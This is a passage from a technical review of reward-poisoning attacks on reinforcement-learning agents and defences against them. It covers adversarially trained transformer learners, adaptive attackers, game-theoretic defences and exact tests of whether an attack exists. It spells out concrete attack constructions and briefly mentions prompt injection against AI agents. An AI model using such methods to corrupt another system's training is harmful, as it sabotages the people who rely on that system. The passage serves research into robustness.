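The attackers of Thompson sampling, which trained for only 20 rounds, also seem to have missed the strongest attacks. Raising their budget from 1 to 3 increased Thompson sampling's regret from 30.1 to 94.1, but raising the budget to 5 reduced the regret to 65.3. Any attack allowed under a budget of 3 is also allowed under 5, so a thorough search could not have done worse with the larger budget.

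Sasnauskas and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the attacker nor the learner can gain by changing only its own strategy. They argue that a learner at this equilibrium would also withstand other attacks within the budget, because it already faces the worst one. They don't establish whether training reaches the equilibrium, and the results with random perturbations suggest that it didn't in these tests.

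Training against strong attackers is still better than training against noise. A version of AT-DPT trained only on random perturbations had a regret of about 40 against attackers trained on DPT, compared with 24 for the normal version and 60 for DPT itself.

### Attackers that watch the learner

The adaptive attacker is a second transformer with the same design as the learner. It takes the history of the learner's actions and true rewards as input and outputs the false reward. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker reads the learner's Q-table, but this one has to infer the learner's internal state from its behavior, so its input doesn't grow with the number of weights in the learner. The input also leaves out the false rewards the learner received, so the attacker has incomplete information about the learner.

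Watching the learner helped most when the attacker could poison only a small share of the rewards. With 10% of rewards poisoned, adaptive attackers, which watch the learner, pushed the regret of Thompson sampling to 91.0 ± 29.3, while plain attackers pushed it to 27.4 ± 1.6. With 40% poisoned, the difference was within the margin of error. This may be because a large perturbation does the most harm at the start, when an arm's estimate rests on very few rewards, and a plain attacker has to use the same perturbation throughout.

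AT-DPT trained only against plain attackers performed poorly against adaptive ones. At 40%, its regret was 88.1 ± 20.0, about the same as for Thompson sampling (90.2 ± 21.9) and robust UCB (85.1 ± 23.5). Training against adaptive attackers reduced its regret to 37.1 ± 6.6. The abstract's claim that AT-DPT generalises to adaptive attackers is therefore true only if AT-DPT trains against them.

The version trained against adaptive attackers did worse than the version trained against plain ones when it faced plain attackers or no attack. Its regret was 38.0 against plain attackers, compared with 22.8 for the other version, and 21.3 without an attack, compared with 13.8. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest mixing both types of attacker in training, but haven't tried it.

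### Darkroom2 and a short search

Darkroom2 is a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 2. The learner doesn't know where the goals are and has 200 steps to find one and stay there. Staying on the lesser goal for most of the episode earns a little under 200, and staying on the better one earns a little under 400. The attacker chooses a perturbation of −1, 0 or 1 for each of the 125 state-action pairs. Its budget of 10 barely restricts it, because changing 100 of the pairs would not exceed that budget.

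The table shows the true reward per episode when 40% of rewards are poisoned, so higher is better for the learner. Natural policy gradient is a policy-gradient method with more careful updates than the basic version.

| Learner | Attackers trained against this learner | Rounds of attacker training | Attackers trained against AT-DPT | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 242.2 ± 11.9 | 300 | 242.2 ± 11.9 | 267.4 ± 15.1 |
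| DPT | 143.5 ± 11.0 | 300 | 216.1 ± 11.0 | 306.8 ± 7.1 |
| Natural policy gradient | 228.9 ± 4.0 | 5 | 237.2 ± 6.7 | 241.7 ± 7.5 |
| Q-learning | 224.7 ± 7.3 | 5 | 198.1 ± 3.7 | 225.6 ± 5.4 |

(The results table in the paper gives 300 rounds, but the text gives 400.)

Q-learning appears immune to the attackers trained against it because they had only five rounds to learn. Attackers trained for 300 rounds against AT-DPT, a different learner, lowered Q-learning's reward by 27. Training attackers longer against Q-learning itself would presumably do at least as much damage.

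It is less clear how robust natural policy gradient is. The long-trained attackers barely affected it, and attackers trained against it for five rounds did only slightly more. This fits earlier evidence, which Sasnauskas and colleagues cite, that the method tolerates a limited amount of corruption. But attackers designed for AT-DPT may not suit it, and only a longer search could show which explanation is right. The search was probably kept short to limit computation, since both of these learners need around 100 episodes to learn a task and AT-DPT needs one.

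Both learners also did poorly without an attack. Rewards of 226 and 242 suggest that they often settled for the lesser goal, which left an attacker less reward to take away. Q-learning's reward without an attack was 266 in the experiments with 10% poisoning, 242 with 20% and 226 with 40%. The level of poisoning can't affect a learner that nobody attacks, so something else about the learner or its tasks must have differed between the experiments.

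AT-DPT is clearly more robust than DPT, although it earns 39 points less reward when there is no attack. Under attack, its lead over natural policy gradient is mostly within the margin of error. Its main advantage over that method is speed, because it reaches this level of reward in its first episode.

An attack from the middle of AT-DPT's training shows how closely an attacker can tailor its attacks to one learner. The attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3. The learner had never seen a reward of 3 in its original training tasks, and it responded by staying in a low-reward state. After one more round of training, it ignored the added reward. The same attack would only have made the better goal more attractive to a Q-learner. Attacks of this kind may be why attackers trained against DPT raised Q-learning's reward from 225.6 to 238.6.

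In Miniworld, a simulated 3D room, the learner sees small images and has to find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. With 40% of rewards poisoned by attackers trained against AT-DPT, AT-DPT earned 104.8 ± 16.0, DPT 81.2 ± 12.2 and the policy-gradient method PPO 83.5 ± 7.4. At 10%, PPO earned slightly more than AT-DPT, with 117.9 ± 8.4 against 111.1 ± 11.9. PPO never faced attackers trained against it, so the test is weak evidence of its worst-case performance.

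### Does the protection carry over to new attackers?

AT-DPT is robust to attackers of the type it trained against, even if those attackers were trained against another learner. In the bandit tests, attackers trained against Thompson sampling raised its regret only from 24.2 to 29.8. It is also robust to somewhat stronger attackers. A version trained with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3 and 34.9 against those with a budget of 5. But random perturbations with a budget of 5 raised its regret to 69.8 ± 12.6, higher than that of any other learner in the test.

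So the protection seems to cover the attacks that trained attackers tend to use, but not every attack their budget allows. Defences against prompt injection, where text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions, can have a similar gap. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the automated attacker that found more successful attacks produced the weaker defence against unseen ones.

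All the attackers in these experiments were designed only to make the learner do badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) reports that adversarial training, which works against attacks that minimise reward, is ineffective against attacks that steer an agent towards chosen behaviour. The attacks in that paper don't poison rewards, so this is indirect evidence that AT-DPT might not resist an attacker with a target policy.

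A more varied set of opponents might help. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* takes a related approach by adding adversarial variations of the training environments to the data from which the transformer first learns. Few other recent papers seem to train reward-poisoning attackers. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), for instance, the attacker follows a hand-written rule. It targets SAC, an actor-critic learner with two critics, and subtracts a bounded amount from the reward with a fixed probability when the critics disagree, because disagreement indicates when the learner is most sensitive.

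### Defence as a repeated game

AT-DPT comes with no guarantee. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) proves guarantees for a defender facing an adaptive attacker, but does so by restricting what the attacker can do.

In their game, the attacker wants the learner to adopt a fixed target policy. In each round it takes the true reward function $R$ and makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead of its rivals by a margin $m$. The defender sees only the false rewards $\hat R$. It knows how the attack works but not which margin the attacker picked, so it chooses a guess $\hat m$ and solves

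$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho(\pi, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R = A(R, \hat m),$$

where $\rho$ is the policy's return and $A$ is the attack. In words, it considers every true reward function that the attack could have turned into the one it sees, and picks the policy with the best result in the worst of these cases. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this defence for a single attack. Nika and colleagues add a way to learn the guess over many rounds.

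They treat the possible guesses as the arms of a bandit. After each round, the defender learns how well its policy did under the true rewards, and an algorithm called Exp3 makes successful guesses more likely in future. Regret here is the gap between the defender's total return and that of the best single guess in hindsight. With $D$ possible guesses and $T$ rounds, it is at most of the order of

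$$\sqrt{T D \ln D}.$$

For 20 guesses and 10,000 rounds this is about 770, up to a constant factor, so the average loss per round is small and shrinks over time. If an adversary chooses the true rewards, no defence can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ growth. If the rewards are random and the defender learns the true reward function and the attacker's strategy after each round, a second algorithm reduces the growth to between $\log T$ and roughly $T^{1/3}$, depending on how the attacker adapts.

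Nika and colleagues also show that if the defender ignores the false rewards and learns only from past rounds, its regret can grow in proportion to $T$. The same can happen if the defender doesn't know the form of the attack and the attacker switches between two forms.

The test of the defence used a navigation task with nine states and two actions, where the best policy scores 0.45 and the attacker's target policy scores −0.26. A learner with no defence and one that always guessed a margin of 0.5 both kept losing at a steady rate. Exp3 applied directly to all 512 possible policies began to improve only very late in the 10,000 rounds, while Exp3 applied to the 20 possible margins improved much sooner.

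The defender's guarantee requires it to know its true score after every round, which is information that reward poisoning normally corrupts. AT-DPT needs clean tasks and correct answers during training, but no true rewards once it is in use. The attacker in the game also has little to learn, since it only picks one of 20 margins. The regret bound doesn't apply to an attacker like FAA, which doesn't fit this model because it changes its approach during a run.

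## Deciding whether an attack exists at all

A trained attacker that succeeds shows that an attack exists, because anyone can run it again to check. Failure is only weak evidence that none exists, since training can miss an attack that does. In 2020, for example, plain TD3 failed on chains where the hand-designed FAA succeeded. More training can't rule out every possible attack. That requires either an exact solution of the attacker's problem or a proof about the environment.

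### Solving the attacker's problem exactly

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) computes the best possible attack with ordinary planning algorithms. It divides each step into four moments when an attacker could interfere: when the environment enters a state, when the victim observes it, when the victim's action reaches the environment, and when the reward reaches the victim. The state of the attacker's MDP records what has happened so far in the current step. The attacker acts by replacing the latest state, observation, action or reward with another from a permitted set.

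An attacker that knows the environment and the victim's policy can write down this MDP and solve it. An attacker that knows neither can learn the best attack by repeatedly attacking victims that follow the same policy. If rewards take finitely many values, the attacker's MDP is at most polynomially larger than the original, so both methods are efficient.

In one test, an agent had 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid and avoid lava. It scored 3 without an attack, −100 under the best attack on its observations and −160 under the best attack on its actions. No attacker under the same restrictions could do more damage.

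The victim's policy is fixed, so a false reward can't change its later actions. McMahan and colleagues count the false reward toward the victim's total reward, so an attacker that wants to do damage reports the lowest permitted reward every time. An attacker that wants the victim to follow a target policy gains nothing from altering rewards. The grid tests don't include reward attacks.

The method also extends to victims whose actions depend on the past, including learners. But the attacker's MDP must then include the history, and its size grows with a table of the victim's responses to every possible history. The method runs in time polynomial in the size of that table, but the table quickly becomes too large for this to help much. On the five-cell chain, with three possible perturbations and two actions, every step multiplies the number of histories by six. After 13 steps, the length of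 the best attack found in 2020, there are about 13 billion.

The learner's Q-table is a much more compact summary of its history, and using it as the state gives Zhang and colleagues' attack MDP. Zhang and colleagues used deep RL because the table's entries are real numbers, so the attacker can't list all the states.

### When false rewards are not enough

Another approach is to ignore how the learner learns and look for false rewards that make the target policy the best one. Rakhsha and colleagues and Xu and Singh also take this approach. Whether such rewards exist depends on which rewards the attacker may report.

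Rangi, Xu and colleagues study this question in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. All rewards, including false ones, must lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker may not alter the reward for a target action. The second rule keeps the total change to the rewards small, as in Xu and Singh's targeted attack, because the attacker changes nothing while the learner takes target actions.

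The proof that some target policies are then out of reach uses a two-state example. In each state the learner can stay or switch to the other state, and an episode lasts two steps.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to always stay. From the first state, staying twice earns 0.5. The attacker can reduce the switching reward to 0, but a learner that switches and then stays still collects the untouched 0.6 in the second state. Switching therefore looks better by at least 0.1, whatever the attacker does.

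This rules out only attacks that make a small total change to the rewards. If the attacker could alter the rewards for target actions, adding slightly more than 0.05 to the reward for staying in the first state would be enough, but the attacker would have to keep adding that amount for as long as the learner stayed there.

Altering only actions doesn't work in the example either. The attacker replaces the learner's action before it reaches the environment, and the learner credits the result to the action it chose. Switching can never look worse than staying, because it appears to earn exactly what staying earns if the attacker turns "switch" into "stay", and more if the attacker lets the switch through.

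Combining the two attacks solves the problem. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. A learner that tries to switch at the first step gets 0 and remains in the first state, then earns 0.25 by staying at the second step, for a total below 0.5. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. Rangi and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the total corruption grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ against any learner whose regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. An attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than this cannot always succeed, because a known robust learner withstands it.

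If false rewards can take any value, the attacker can succeed by altering rewards alone. In the example, the attacker could report −0.2 for every switch, so that switching and then staying would earn only 0.4. Rangi and colleagues also give an attack for this case that doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities but uses larger penalties to compensate. Once the reward estimates had settled, the attacker would report slightly less than −0.5 for switching at the first step, although any value below −0.1 would be enough.

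The negative result for action attacks rules out only some targets. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) shows that altering actions alone works against one particular learning algorithm for a restricted class of target policies, with an attack cost that grows only logarithmically.

### An exact condition for linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test that an attacker or defender can run on a specific environment and target policy. It applies to linear MDPs, where a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, the features, describes each pair of state and action. The length of this vector is at most 1. At each step $h$ of an episode, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features:

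$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,P_h^{(i)}(s').$$

Here $\theta_h$ contains the reward weights, and each $P_h^{(i)}$ is a probability distribution over next states. The features can be complicated functions, such as the output of a neural network. An environment with finitely many states and actions is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

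An environment is *attackable* for a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in all but a vanishing share of $T$ episodes. The total change to the rewards must also grow more slowly than $T$. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. To decide whether an environment is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

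$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) &\ge Q^\dagger_h(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s),\\
\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h &= \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2 &\le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint requires $Q^\dagger$, the action value under the false rewards, to be at least $\epsilon$ higher for the target action than for any other action. The second leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. Both apply only to states that the target policy visits at step $h$. The third limits the size of the false weights. The theorem is that the environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^* > 0$.

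One direction of the proof also gives the attack. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker reports the reward computed from the false weights. Each departure then adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the learner's regret, so a learner with total regret $R_T$ can depart at most $R_T/\epsilon^*$ times. Both the number of departures and the attack cost therefore grow more slowly than $T$.

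For the other direction, suppose an attack succeeds with little poisoning although $\epsilon^*$ is negative. The learner then takes target actions in nearly every episode and receives mostly true rewards for them, so its estimates for those actions approach the true values. Because the learner still prefers the target actions, its estimates yield false weights that satisfy the constraints with a lead of at least zero. This contradicts the negative $\epsilon^*$. A lead of exactly zero also counts as robust.

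This second half uses one learner, a modified version of LSVI-UCB, which fits action values by linear regression and adds a bonus for uncertain ones. "Robust" therefore means that at least one no-regret learner resists every attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards. Another learner in the same environment might still be vulnerable to such an attack.

### How features can protect a learner

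For example, a recommender might choose between a short clip and a long one, estimating each clip's value only from its length. The length feature is 0.4 for the short clip and 0.8 for the long one, the reward weight is 0.5, and the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.4. The attacker wants the recommender to choose the short clip.

If the attacker reports low rewards for the long clip, the recommender lowers its estimated weight on length. This lowers the estimate for the short clip too, and the long clip still ranks higher. The order would reverse only if the weight were negative, which is inconsistent with the honest rewards for the short clip. Here $\epsilon^* = 0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, so the environment is robust.

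Suppose the recommender also uses a feature for music, which is 0 for the short clip and 0.6 for the long one. The attacker can leave the weight on length at 0.5 and teach the recommender a weight of −0.5 on music. The recommender then estimates the long clip's reward as $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, which is less than the short clip's 0.2, so the environment is attackable. Adding the feature made the attack possible without changing the clips or their true rewards.

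Whether an attack exists can also depend on small details of the rules. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a lead of −0.1 for the two-state example above. This value is correct if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and episodes can start in either state. But their program limits only the length of the weight vector, which permits negative rewards. Solving it as written gives a lead of about +1.7. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 but every episode starts in the first state, the lead is +0.25, because the target policy never visits the second state and the attacker can lower the reward for staying there.

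They also state that replacing the limit on the weights with a bound $\Delta$ on each perturbation makes their condition reproduce Zhang and colleagues' threshold $\Delta_3$. This can't be exact, because on the five-cell chain $\Delta_3$ is 0.132, while the actual boundary is 0.103 if the attacker may alter the rewards for target actions and 1.385 if it may not.

Standard software can solve the program efficiently in a finite environment. When the target policy is fixed, every action value is a linear function of the false reward weights, much as in Ma and colleagues' attack on stored data. For attackers that can only flip preference labels, Yang and colleagues give a quick test that can rule an attack out but not confirm one. One flip shifts the training gradient by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the training method, so an attack that needs a shift of length $L$ is impossible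 with fewer than $L/(2\beta)$ flips.

### Predictions for deep-RL tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximate them with CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which rewards and transitions are roughly linear. They applied it to three control tasks and to FrozenLake, a small grid world. The attacker wanted the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards, the MountainCar to climb the wrong hill and the Pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright.

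CTRL produces different features each time it runs, and the same task was predicted to be attackable with some features and robust with others. For each task, the researchers collected 100 sets of features predicted to be attackable and 100 predicted to be robust, then ran the white-box attack for 20,000 episodes on each set. They checked whether the attacker changed the rewards less over time and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the percentage of cases that matched the prediction.

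| Task | Attackable: spending slowed | Attackable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: spending did not slow | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

The results for attackable cases are convincing, except perhaps on FrozenLake, where the attack counted as successful if the agent merely failed to reach its original goal. The robust cases are harder to interpret. The attack comes from the same program that predicted failure, so its failure doesn't show that a different attack would also fail. The researchers also stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand to get enough cases of each kind. Some of the resulting features may have been too crude for an agent to learn the target behaviour even from rewards designed to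 teach it, which would also look like robustness.

The same task can receive both verdicts, so the test measures how vulnerable a learner is when it relies on certain features, not whether HalfCheetah itself is attackable. When discussing the theorem, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that it may guarantee nothing about the original environment, although in their conclusion they refer to accurate predictions there.

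Errors in the features, which CTRL has to learn, are probably the main risk. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, the researchers added noise to the reward weights. At the highest noise level, the verdict was right in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases where $\epsilon^*$ was within 0.1 of zero. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels.

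### What is left for a search

A positive $\epsilon^*$ doesn't measure how quickly an attack can succeed. The theorem concerns what happens as the number of episodes grows without limit, so it doesn't distinguish an attack that takes 13 steps from one that takes 9,430. It also doesn't cover states that the target policy never visits. If the learner on the five-cell chain always starts next to the goal, the target policy goes straight to the goal and never visits the leftmost cell. The chain is then trivially attackable, although teaching the learner what to do in the leftmost cell was the hard part for every attacker in 2020.

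The Q-learner in those experiments isn't covered either, because it is not a no-regret learner. It never stops exploring at random on a tenth of its steps, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The deep-RL algorithms that most recent attacks target don't come with a guarantee of low regret, so experiments are needed to find out whether they can be poisoned with little tampering.

For an environment whose model is unknown, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy for about $\sqrt{T}$ episodes while gathering data, then penalises departures from that policy. The attack cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ under many conditions, including a particular type of learner. If the attacker can't confirm a positive lead from its data, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". The researchers note that this means only that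 their construction failed and that another attack might work, so the result is as inconclusive as an unsuccessful training run.

None of these papers uses its results to guide or check a trained reward-poisoning attacker. The linear-MDP program could be used for both where its assumptions hold. A trained attacker could start from the false rewards the program finds and improve on them, as TD3 did with FAA's attack. If training failed despite a positive $\epsilon^*$, researchers would know that an attack requiring little reward corruption existed and that training had failed to find it.
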